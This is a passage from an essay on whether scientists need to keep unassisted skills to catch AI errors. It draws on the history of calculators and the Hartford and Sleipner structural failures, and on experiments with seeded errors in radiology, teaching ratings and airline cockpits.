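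Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies reached a similar conclusion. Pupils calculated and solved problems better when they had calculators in both lessons and tests. When they had calculators only in lessons, the results were mixed, but they did no worse than other pupils. There is least evidence about children in Grade 4 or below, who are the greatest worry because they are learning basic arithmetic. Brookings notes that fewer than a fifth of Ellington's studies included them.

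*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites both syntheses as evidence that calculators improved skills instead of eroding them, and so urges caution about claims that AI will cause deskilling. This summarizes the averages fairly but omits the Grade 4 result. A bad result in one grade out of thirteen could be chance, and Brian Smith's later analysis of 24 studies found no significant effect in Grades 4 to 6. Still, many children are learning long multiplication and division in Grade 4, so that is where one would most expect harm.

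Other studies suggest that pupils who have not yet learned the skill are most at risk. *Use of Calculators* (Cavanagh, 2008) reports an experiment on multiplication by Bethany Rittle-Johnson of Vanderbilt University and a student, Alexander Kmicikewycz. Calculators did not affect the performance of children who already knew multiplication well, but they set back children who were struggling with it.

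Whether people attempt an answer before seeing the tool's also matters. McCauliff's *The Calculator in the Elementary Classroom* describes an experiment in which Danielle McNamara, then at the University of Colorado, taught children simple multiplication in two ways. Both groups had calculators, but one group copied the answer from the display, while the other wrote down an answer before looking. Copying took about half the training time and worked moderately well. Two weeks later, on a test without calculators, the children who had copied the answers had become slower, while those who had worked them out had not. Section 2 raised the concern that a checker who sees the AI's answer before forming her own is less independent. The same habit may also affect how well she retains the skill.

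In a more radical experiment in England in the late 1980s, teachers in the Calculator-Aware Number project let children use calculators whenever they liked. They stopped teaching the standard written methods of arithmetic and put more effort into mental calculation. According to Cambridge Mathematics (2017), children from the project were afterwards more likely than others to calculate in their heads, and they chose more efficient methods. The project had no clear long-term effect on their results. This is the best classroom evidence that students can move to higher-level skills when a tool replaces lower-level ones, because these children were no longer taught the written methods. The project also required teachers to replace those methods with specific work on mental calculation. The researchers could not control which children had calculators at home.

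In most of the other studies, the children used calculators alongside traditional teaching, so they kept practising arithmetic by hand. These studies show that people can use a tool for years and keep the skill it replaces if someone keeps teaching it, but they don't show that people could do without the skill. Someone who favours keeping the old skill could cite the same studies to show that doing so is not much of a burden.

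Neither synthesis measured whether pupils could tell when an answer was wrong. The closest results concern estimation, the skill the slide rule demanded. These favoured calculators but were not statistically significant. Teachers in some early trials thought that pupils with calculators were more likely to ask whether an answer was reasonable before moving on, but these were only impressions. Researchers have since tested error detection far more directly, by rigging calculators to give wrong answers.

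In *What to Trust*, McCulloch, Kenney and Keene asked 111 American calculus students to imagine solving a problem by hand, checking it on a graphing calculator and getting a different answer. Sixty said they would trust the calculator, 39 their own work and 12 neither. Most of the 60 explained that it is easy to make a careless mistake by hand. Students' choices had no detectable link to how good their teachers thought they were at mathematics. The survey asked about an imagined case, so it doesn't show what the students would do in an exam. But it suggests that people can have a skill without trusting it over a machine, and a checker needs both the skill and the trust.

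The students' preference was also sensible, because when a person and a working calculator disagree about arithmetic, the person is usually wrong. Trusting the machine would serve them less well if it made more mistakes. *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, from the English charity the Education Endowment Foundation, suggests teaching pupils to estimate the answer to a tricky calculation before working it out exactly on the calculator. Estimating first would help with either kind of machine.

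### Petroski and two collapses

Engineers have been less cheerful about the slide rule's disappearance. Henry Petroski, an engineer at Duke University who wrote about failures, devoted a chapter of *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) to it. He argued that an engineer who could read only three digits from a slide rule never forgot that her answer was approximate, and that having to place the decimal point herself gave her a feel for how large a force or a beam should be. A computer prints many more digits than the data justify, and a young engineer who has never worked without one may not recognise an absurd result.

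He also argued that computers changed what engineers built. An engineer working by hand could not analyse a very complicated structure, so she chose a simpler one and added material to be safe. With a computer, she could analyse the complicated structure and remove any steel that was unnecessary according to the analysis. This left less margin if the analysis was wrong. By this argument, computers made checking more important while giving engineers less practice at it.

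One of his examples was the roof of the Hartford Civic Center, a sports arena in Connecticut. The roof was a lattice of steel bars covering about 300 by 360 feet, and its designers relied on a computer analysis. The roof collapsed under snow and ice early on 18 January 1978, a few hours after about 5,000 people had left a basketball game. Nobody was hurt.

Investigators hired by the city concluded that the analysis had treated certain long bars at the top of the lattice as if braces held them firmly at their midpoints. Near the edges of the real roof, the braces did not. A slender bar under compression fails by bowing sideways, and the load at which it does so is

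$$P = \frac{\pi^2 E I}{L^2}$$

where $E$ is the stiffness of the steel, $I$ depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and $L$ is the distance between the points that hold it in place. A 30-foot bar with a firm brace in the middle has an $L$ of 15 feet. Without the brace, $L$ doubles and the bar can carry only a quarter of the load.

An engineer with a slide rule could work this out in a few minutes, but she would get the same wrong answer as the computer if she also took $L$ to be 15 feet. Hand calculation would have helped only if it made her look at the joint and ask whether it could hold the bar. It might have, because having to write down a value for $L$ gives her a reason to wonder where the value comes from.

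A simpler warning came during construction, when the roof sagged about twice as much as the analysis had predicted. Noticing the difference did not require any skill that had been lost. When people raised it, the engineers replied that some discrepancy between calculation and reality was to be expected. Their response looks like *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence or judgement.

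The collapse had causes besides the computer. The designers had underestimated the weight of the roof by about a fifth. Several contractors had split the work, and no independent structural engineer oversaw all of it. Other investigators blamed twisting bars or a faulty weld for starting the collapse. Hartford is therefore a weaker example for the argument that scientists must keep their unassisted skills than people often suppose.

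The Sleipner A platform is a stronger example. Its base was a cluster of tall concrete cells, built to stand on the floor of the North Sea and support a gas platform. On 23 August 1991, builders were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord as a test when a wall gave way at a depth of about 65 metres. The base sank and broke up on the bottom. The crew escaped, but the loss came to roughly $700 million.

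The designers had used a finite-element program, which divides a structure into small blocks and solves the equations for all the blocks together. The blocks were too coarse and too distorted where the cells met, so the program understated the shear force in the walls (the force that tends to slide one part of a wall past the next) by about 47%. A finer analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at 62 metres, close to where it did.

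A hand estimate would probably have exposed this error. The wall behaves roughly like a short beam holding back the water, and each end has to carry about half the load. If the pressure is $p$ and the wall spans a distance $L$, the shear force at each end, for every metre of height, is about

$$V \approx \frac{pL}{2}$$

The formula ignores many details of the real wall, so its result might be quite inaccurate, but it should not be off by a factor of nearly two. The checker had to know which quantity to estimate. Checking that the total weight and total water pressure were sensible would not have been enough, because the program could get both right and still misplace the force within the wall.

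This failure, too, had a second cause. The designers had reinforced the joints between the cells with steel bars, but some of the bars were too short to anchor properly. With better reinforcement, the wall might have held despite the faulty analysis. Nobody caught either mistake in review.

The owners needed a new base quickly and could not wait for a complete new computer analysis. The designers returned to the hand methods they had used about twenty years earlier for the first platforms of this type, according to *The Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Selby, Vecchio and colleagues, 1997). By the time the new computer results arrived, they had finished the design and built most of the structure. The replacement went into service in 1993. In this case, unassisted skill was more important for continuing the work after an error than for catching the error, and a few experienced people were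 enough.

### How far the calculator resembles AI

Of these examples, multiplying with a calculator is the least like what AI does in science. The problem 37.2 × 0.0584 has one right answer, so the manufacturer could check the calculator's result in advance, and a working calculator almost never gets it wrong. Most wrong answers occur because the user enters the problem incorrectly. Many of those errors are large enough that the user can catch them by estimating the answer with rounded numbers.

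A request to analyse leaf readings leaves far more choices open, including which readings to count as independent, which to discard and what to compare. In the plant scientist's first analysis, only the standard error was wrong, and its size looked ordinary, so a feel for how green leaves are would not have revealed the mistake.

The plant scientist could have done a rough check by averaging the leaves on each plant and comparing the two sets of ten averages by eye, just as the engineer estimated 37.2 × 0.0584 by calculating 40 × 0.06. This takes much less skill than fitting the full model. But while the engineer's shortcut works for any multiplication, the plant scientist needs some grasp of the method to know that she should average the leaves on each plant.

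The finite-element program is a closer precedent, because its users could get a precise and plausible answer that was badly wrong. But engineers still chose the blocks, and the program only solved the equations. An AI agent doing the same job today might choose the blocks, run the program and write a persuasive explanation of why the blocks were adequate. Margondai and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI takes over the composition as well. They treat this as a hypothesis about why AI might break the pattern set by calculators, supported by only early and limited evidence.

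The difference is also only partial. Bisht and colleagues discuss several of the best-known successes of AI in science, including a proposed drug for an eye disease and the generation of millions of candidate crystal structures. In each case, human researchers still specified the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success. So people may still choose the question when an AI system chooses the method, and a clear criterion of success can make some errors in the method easy to find. However, the plant scientist in the greenhouse case chose the question and still ended up with the wrong standard error.

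Supporters of the upward shift can reply that the comparison is unfair to AI, because AI is new and calculators have had fifty years to improve. The HP-35 had a fault when it went on sale. If a user took the natural logarithm of 2.02 and then reversed the operation, the display showed 2. Hewlett-Packard had sold about 25,000 of the calculators before it discovered the fault. Checking the answer by rounding would never have caught an error of 1%, though 2 and 2.02 are a whole mark apart on a slide rule.

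In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers when his results stopped agreeing. He traced the discrepancy to the Pentium processor, which divided some pairs of numbers incorrectly. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong. Nicely could not have done billions of divisions by hand. He found the fault by comparing the Pentium with other computers and patiently ruling out other explanations, including errors in his own code.

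The reply is persuasive, because people learned to trust these machines by testing them, publishing the faults and comparing one machine with another, and most users never had to keep practising long division to do this. Finite-element analysis developed in the same way. Since 1983, the British organisation NAFEMS has published standard problems with known answers for engineers to test their programs on. There is no obvious reason why scientists could not build similar tests for AI systems that analyse data.

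But such tests work best when the task is fully specified. Someone can test a processor by giving it divisions with known answers, and the results will be just as valid for the next user. A test of an AI system, like the plant scientist's invented data, covers only the mistakes that its designers thought of. In the Sleipner case, the finite-element program was mature commercial software, and it correctly solved the model that its users gave it. Better software would have prevented the disaster only if it had detected that the model was bad. AI systems may come to do this more reliably than engineers, which would make the upward shift much safer than it was in 1991, but we can't tell from the calculator's history whether they will.

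### Failures and successes that nobody recorded

These examples are a poor sample of what happened when tools replaced skills, because roofs get official inquiries only when they collapse. Suppose that engineers working by hand would have made fatal mistakes in 10 of every 10,000 large structures, and that computers prevented all 10 but introduced 4 new ones. A historian who collected collapses from the computer age would find the 4 failures that a hand estimate might have caught, but no record of the 10 that computers prevented. Those 4 failures would make the loss of the slide rule look dangerous, even though fewer structures collapsed.

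Other omissions have the opposite effect and make the record understate what hand skills contributed. If an engineer's rough estimate exposes a bad computer model before construction starts, her firm corrects the drawings and probably publishes nothing. Such cases might be common, and no one knows which omission is larger.

Engineers made the same kinds of mistakes before they had computers. When the designers of the Quebec Bridge lengthened its main span, they failed to recalculate its weight properly, and the finished bridge would have been much heavier than they had assumed. In August 1907, engineers on the site reported that some of the main compression members were visibly bending, but work continued while they disagreed about what it meant. The bridge fell on the 29th and killed 75 workers. The Hartford case also involved an underestimated weight and an ignored deformation, so the use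 of a computer may not explain those errors.

The calculator is also a biased choice of precedent. It became the standard example of a harmless replacement because it proved very reliable. People who expect AI to follow the same course have picked a success and assumed that AI will be another. Their opponents are similarly selective when they pick Sleipner, a failure.

Perhaps the most serious gap in this evidence concerns people who never had the old skill. The engineers who first bought calculators had trained on slide rules, and many must have kept estimating out of habit for the rest of their careers. Most of the pupils in the calculator studies were also learning arithmetic by hand. Both groups are more like the plant scientist, who once knew how to fit her model, than like her student, who never learned. The Sleipner designers could fall back on hand methods because some of them had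 designed platforms that way in the 1970s. If the base had sunk twenty years later, most of those people would have retired.

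## Experiments: who notices when a machine is wrong

An experimenter can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, which accident reports can't show, by planting a known mistake, called a *seeded error*, and recording who notices it. If some checkers have a skill and others lack it, the *detection gap* is the difference between the shares of seeded errors the two groups catch. People who think unassisted skill protects science from machine error should expect this gap to be large.

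### A rigged calculator

The simplest experiments of this kind used arithmetic. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) reports three of them, run on 482 American undergraduates who believed they were helping to test a tutoring program. The students solved problems with an on-screen calculator that the researchers had programmed to give some wrong answers. One problem asked for the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and the calculator displayed 60 instead of 52. Another asked for the price of one credit hour when twelve cost $6,766, and the calculator displayed $648 instead of $563.83.

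The researchers counted a student as suspecting the calculator if she retyped the calculation, or if she ignored the display and entered the right answer. Students whose calculators worked correctly almost never retyped these problems, so retyping was a fairly clear sign of doubt.

In the first experiment, the rigged calculator added 15% to the true answers. In the second it added 120%, which gave the grandmother's age as 114. The third repeated the second but offered students a chance to win a gift card if they did well. The table shows how many of the students who used the calculator on each problem were suspicious.

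| Problem | 15% added | 120% added | 120% added, with a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in 1994 of someone born in 1942 | 20 of 94 | 53 of 87 | 53 of 96 |
| $6,766 divided by 12 | 8 of 109 | 16 of 110 | 28 of 94 |

The most worrying result is that 74 of the 94 students neither rechecked nor corrected an answer that was eight years out, though nearly all of them could presumably have subtracted 1942 from 1994 on paper. When the researchers asked for feedback at the end, only 4 of the 120 students with a rigged calculator mentioned any suspicion.

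The students also took a 28-question test of numeracy (the grasp of numbers and basic mathematical ideas), and those with higher scores were more likely to become suspicious in all three experiments. In the fitted models, a student who scored 4.5 points higher, about one standard deviation, had between 1.7 and 3 times the odds of showing suspicion. But more numerate students used the calculator as much as the others did. This fits Messeri and Crockett's suggestion that being able to do the work protects people even when they let a tool do it.

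Motivation seems to have mattered less. Students who could win a prize scored higher on the numeracy test than those in the earlier experiments, but they were no more suspicious of the calculator. The researchers also delayed the calculator's answer by four seconds, hoping students would estimate it, but this made no detectable difference.

Half the students saw the problems as stories, and half saw them as bare sums, such as 1,994 minus 1,942. When LaCour and colleagues compared the three experiments, they found that raising the error from 15% to 120% increased suspicion only among students who saw the stories. Anyone who knows how long people live can tell that a grandmother born in 1942 was not 114 in 1994, but a student has to do at least part of the subtraction to see that she was not 60.

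Both sides of the dispute can use this result. Knowledge of the subject was enough to catch an absurd answer, as people who favour the upward shift would expect, but catching a plausible wrong answer required something close to the skill needed to produce the right one. The plant scientist's standard error was three times too small but looked ordinary, so it is more like the age of 60 than the age of 114.

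The second and third experiments also included answers that broke a rule of arithmetic. For example, the calculator gave −63 for −9 × −7 and 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9. In the second experiment, 42 of 72 users were suspicious of −63, and 26 of 99 were suspicious of 3.45. Students were no more likely to notice a broken rule than a large numerical error, and they noticed fewer errors of both kinds when the problems were harder.

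### Radiologists and wrong advice

Radiologists are a better guide to scientists than undergraduates doing sums for course credit, because they train for years to judge images and their mistakes have consequences. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a category on a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

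| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the inexperienced ones, by about 26 percentage points, while the moderately experienced did only five points better. Yet the very experienced radiologists were still wrong more than half the time, so their experience gave them little protection. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, in which Dratsch says he was surprised that the advice affected them too.

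When the advice was right, the same two groups were less than three points apart. A hospital that looked only at these cases would conclude that experience hardly mattered. Similarly, scientists in a laboratory whose AI system is nearly always right could lose a skill, and the loss would show in their results only in the few cases where the system failed.

The radiologists in the experiment did not read the same mammograms without advice, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, says the experiment's figures cannot be applied directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

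A later British study avoided both problems. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience assessed 60 cases without AI, then the same 60 with a commercial AI system six weeks later. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed. The readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it.

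They can hardly have lost the skill in six weeks. Eye-tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with the AI (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47), but this change seems too small to explain the drop on its own. The lack of an alert from the system probably also affected how they judged what they saw.

The readers did better with the AI when its error was a false alarm. On 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged, they gave the all-clear more often with the AI than without it (39% against 21%). Every reader did the unaided round first, so the study cannot rule out that they had become less willing to recall anyone for further tests by the second round. That would also account for some of the missed cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work as a pilot whose results the researchers want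 to use in designing larger studies.

Experience sometimes protects completely against a machine's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. When an AI system raised false alarms, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30. For very experienced readers, the number stayed at 19 of 30. With so few readers, this could be luck. But it makes sense that experts resist false alarms better than omissions, because a false alarm directs them to a spot they can examine and dismiss, while an omission gives them no such spot.

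Other studies confirm that wrong advice influences people, though its effect varies. Radiologists in Milan followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

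These experiments contain far more wrong advice than a radiologist would normally get, so they don't imply that AI makes radiologists worse overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 breast examinations, half of which showed cancer, and were better at telling cancers from healthy breasts when they had an AI system's help.

Some of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary deference people show a colleague. Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed a human with second readers who followed an AI system. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still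 lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms. An experiment that measures only how often people follow a wrong machine cannot show whether they would follow a wrong colleague even more often.

### Experts who saw the error and kept their own rating

Scientists often have to check judgements that have no exact answer. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested a similar kind of checking with an AI system that rates teaching videos in physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. Twelve people with teaching experience, from universities in Taiwan, first rated 12 videos by themselves, giving scores from 1 to 5 for ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Then they saw the AI's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own.

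The researchers had planted 26 errors by moving the AI's score up or down by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the tampering. An expert counted as catching an error if she rated her agreement with the false score 2 or less on a five-point scale.

On average, the experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, which turn the worst possible score into the best or the reverse. They may have missed some errors because teaching quality is partly a matter of taste. The experts' own ratings agreed only moderately with one another, so a strange score from the AI could pass for a difference of opinion.

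These detection rates are probably higher than in everyday work, where nobody asks a scientist to say whether she agrees with each judgement an AI system makes.

The experts seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21% after seeing a seeded error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a gap between recognising a bad score and acting on it, but an expert who has already given a sound rating should keep it when the AI's is wrong. By that standard the experts did well. Of the 312 ratings for which they saw a seeded error, they moved only about 11 (less than 4%) towards the false score, or about one in six of those they revised.

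The radiologists in the mammography experiment, who worked in Cologne and elsewhere, followed wrong advice far more often than the teachers did. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but one likely reason is that the teachers had settled on a rating before they saw the AI's, whereas the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion along with the image. That would fit Section 2's point about reading the AI's answer first. Taib's readers had also judged every case alone first, but six weeks earlier, and they had to judge each case afresh while seeing the AI's prompts.

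The teachers missed one real error that the AI system caught. A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All twelve accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Teaching experience did not make up for not knowing the biology, just as training in optics did not make up for not knowing gravitational-wave physics in Collins's test.

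One researcher, who had already read the AI's comments, decided which ratings were correct. The detection rates held up when Dong and colleagues used the experts' unaided ratings as the standard. But they did not sort the experts by skill, so the study measures how often experts catch errors, not how much their expertise helped.

### What a person adds to a better machine

Experiments that plant errors in a machine's output favour people who distrust the machine. In ordinary work the machine is usually right, perhaps more often than the person checking it, who can do harm by overruling it.

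*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

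Two tasks from a single study illustrate the split. In each, people saw the AI's prediction and then made the final decision.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves over the machine. If so, this is good evidence for keeping unassisted skill, because a scientist who could no longer do the work would also lose the ability to tell when the AI had done it badly. But this is a hypothesis. The people who judged birds and the people who judged hotel reviews came from the same pool, so the comparison varied the task rather than anyone's training, and fake reviews may just be hard for everybody to identify.

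A little algebra shows what a person has to do to improve on a machine. Let the machine be wrong in a share $e$ of cases. The person corrects a share $d$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $f$ of its right ones. The combination beats the machine alone only if she corrects more answers than she spoils:

$$e\,d > (1-e)\,f$$

If the machine is wrong 27% of the time, as in the table, $d$ has to be at least 2.7 times $f$. If it is wrong 1% of the time, $d$ has to be more than 99 times $f$. A scientist who corrected 60% of that machine's errors but spoiled 1% of its right answers would add more errors than she removed. A checker's false alarms therefore matter more as the machine gets better, and Section 2's calculation with two checkers left them out.

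The teachers in Taiwan caught 44% of errors and rejected 10% of correct scores. If rejecting a wrong score always corrected it and rejecting a correct score always introduced an error, their checking would improve accuracy only when the system was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

A scientist is seldom forced into such a choice. When a result looks wrong to her, she can rerun the analysis, ask a colleague or repeat the experiment, and a false alarm then takes up time but doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. So she may still improve the results of a machine that outperforms her, provided she responds to her doubts with another check instead of simply substituting her own answer. Few researchers have studied arrangements like this. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only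 three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

Most of those experiments used AI systems older than today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, code and images. Almost none of these papers had been in the earlier analysis, and the pattern was much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, though the team warns that the division may not have caused the improvement.

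AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis. The team checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and used a second AI model to check more, so confidence in the result depends partly on the kind of checking in dispute. The team also acknowledges that the analysis does not show whether people keep their skills.

Too much distrust of AI can do as much harm as too little. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access mostly failed to benefit from the model's better answers. Unassisted skill could even contribute to this failure if it makes people confident enough to ignore good advice.

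### Scientists checking AI research

Experiments on working scientists with current AI systems are scarce. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest example. Its system carries out research projects and stores every step. Scientists can use an "audit agent", a separate AI program, to search the records, trace a claim to its evidence and rerun analyses. The team planted errors in the system's work, and scientists with an audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand.

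Unassisted review of AI research may be nearly useless, but the fourteenfold improvement alone doesn't show this, because the same ratio could mean going from catching 1 error in 100 to 14, or from 7 to 98. The scientists without the agent also had only the paper and the code, whereas the agent could consult the full record of the project, so better records may explain part of the improvement.

Queen and colleagues varied the tool and not the scientists, which is the bigger limitation for the dispute over skill. Someone who had never fitted a model might have found just as many errors by asking the audit agent to look for them, or the agent might have helped only people who knew what to ask. In a separate test, an audit agent working alone scored 96.5% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were real. That would leave a person little to add, at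 least for artificial errors of that type. Other AI reviewers leave more for a person to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak 2026), the best single system caught 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers.

Errors are probably harder to see in an AI research report than on a calculator's display, because a language model supplies reasons and references along with its answer. The students who accepted 60 as the grandmother's age did so without reading any argument for it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) finds that fluent wording and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators.

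### Skilled people and the effect of the skill

Numerate students were more suspicious of the calculator, and experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong advice. Their skill may not be the reason, because people who have a skill also differ in other ways from people who lack it. Numerate students may be more careful, and a radiologist with 15 years' experience may be more willing to contradict a machine because she has seen many machines fail.

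In an extreme case, mathematical skill could contribute nothing to catching a calculator's errors, even if numerate students catch more of them. Suppose careful students notice 60% of the errors and careless students 10%, whatever their mathematical ability. If 80% of numerate students and 20% of the others are careful, the numerate group will catch 50% of errors and the other group 20%. Teaching the second group more mathematics would not close this 30-point gap.

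The researchers deliberately varied many things, including the size of the error, the wording of the problem, the prize and whether readers had AI at all, but none of them varied people's skill. To find out what a skill contributes, they would have to randomly choose some people to learn it, or to lose it through disuse, and then compare how many seeded errors each group caught. The evidence that skilled people catch more errors is therefore much better than the evidence that retraining people, or keeping them in practice, would have the same effect.

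The missing experiment also matters for students who have never learned to work without AI. An inexperienced radiologist in 2023 was still learning to read mammograms by eye, so she may not represent someone who has used AI since the first day of training and will never learn to work without it. That person could be worse at catching errors, or better if she has spent years practicing finding the machine's mistakes.

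Even if a skill does help people catch more errors, that would not prove the skill is necessary for catching them. Most of these experiments tested one checker at a time, with no reviewer or second AI system checking after her. The very experienced radiologists caught errors that the inexperienced ones missed, but a second reader might have caught the same errors.

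## Observation at work: which skills fade and which last

Most evidence on how years of automation affect a skill comes from professions other than science. Airline pilots, for example, have worked with capable automated systems for decades. On a Boeing 747-400, the pilot can enter the whole route before take-off, and a computer then tracks the aircraft's position and calculates when to turn and descend. A second system monitors the instruments, reports failures and often recommends a remedy.

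### Sixteen pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a 747 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, almost three quarters of that time in aircraft with a navigation computer. They flew arrivals, landing approaches and abandoned landings while the researchers varied how much of the automation the pilots could use. A co-pilot working for the researchers carried out orders but gave no advice.

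The pilots mostly flew well by hand. All 16 had once trained to fly without the autopilot or the flight director (a display that shows which way to move the controls), but only two still practised this even occasionally. During arrivals without either aid, they strayed from 13 of 144 assigned courses, speeds and altitudes, compared with 5 of 144 with full automation, a difference that could be due to chance. They did worse during abandoned landings, which are hectic. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

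They had more trouble when they lost the navigation computer and had to find their way with radio beacons. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, and all but one flew to it. The serious mistakes came afterwards:

- Four pilots read a lower altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it.
- Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot who can't land must climb away, by two nautical miles or more.
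- Three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one of the 16 pilots made no navigation mistakes. The others evidently remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what they had to do next. Without the computer, a pilot has to keep and update a mental picture of the flight, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

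Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so their study can't show that anyone had got worse. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating by beacon, although all 16 reported considerable training in it. Researchers in a 1971 study did test the same pilots twice, once after training them to proficiency and again after four months without flying. The pilots kept their well-learned hand-eye skills but became significantly worse at recalling procedures, calculating in their heads and picturing the aircraft's position. Those pilots had not flown at all during the four months, though, whereas airline pilots fly constantly and can watch the computer navigate.

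### Three broken instruments

Another part of the simulator study came closer to testing whether pilots catch errors. Without telling the pilots, the researchers disabled the system that warns of instrument failures. In one test they made the pilot's altimeter lag, and in another they skewed the heading indicator. In both cases, other instruments in the cockpit still read correctly. In a third test they blocked the system that measures airspeed, so every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong.

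| Pilots out of 16 who... | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| visibly compared other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

The pilots were better at noticing a problem than at working out what it was and acting on it. In 47 of 48 cases they remarked that something was wrong, a far better record than that of the undergraduates with the rigged calculator. But all five pilots who did not compare the altimeters left their assigned altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who compared them, perhaps because some looked only after an alarm had sounded.

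The pilots who left their altitude had followed the broken altimeter and ignored the flight director, which would have kept them at the right height. Too much trust in automation therefore doesn't explain the altimeter result.

The pilots could not solve the airspeed problem by comparing instruments, because the readings all came from one blocked system and were wrong together. They had to infer the aircraft's true state from other evidence, such as its pitch and engine thrust. Fifteen of the 16 eventually diagnosed the fault, but half of them set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

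Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training. They did no better than the others in any of the three tests. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures, which does not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. With so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a warning to people who favour retaining unassisted skills, because practising familiar exercises may preserve little more than the ability to do those exercises.

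### Whether checking uses the skills that weakened

A checker needs some idea of what should happen to notice when something else does. She also has to know which step comes next and work out why a result looks odd. The pilots had trouble with roughly these skills. Moving the controls smoothly is more like typing the commands that fit a statistical model, a skill that helps little with checking the model. If scientists resemble pilots, the plant scientist who has relied on AI for years might still remember the commands but forget to ask whether she should count leaves or plants.

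This is a problem for the upward shift, whose supporters expect people to spend the time a machine saves on higher-level work. The designers of cockpit automation had the same hope, and one of their stated aims was to let pilots concentrate on the progress of the flight. But the navigation computer also tracked that progress, just as an AI agent that runs a whole analysis also decides what to do next.

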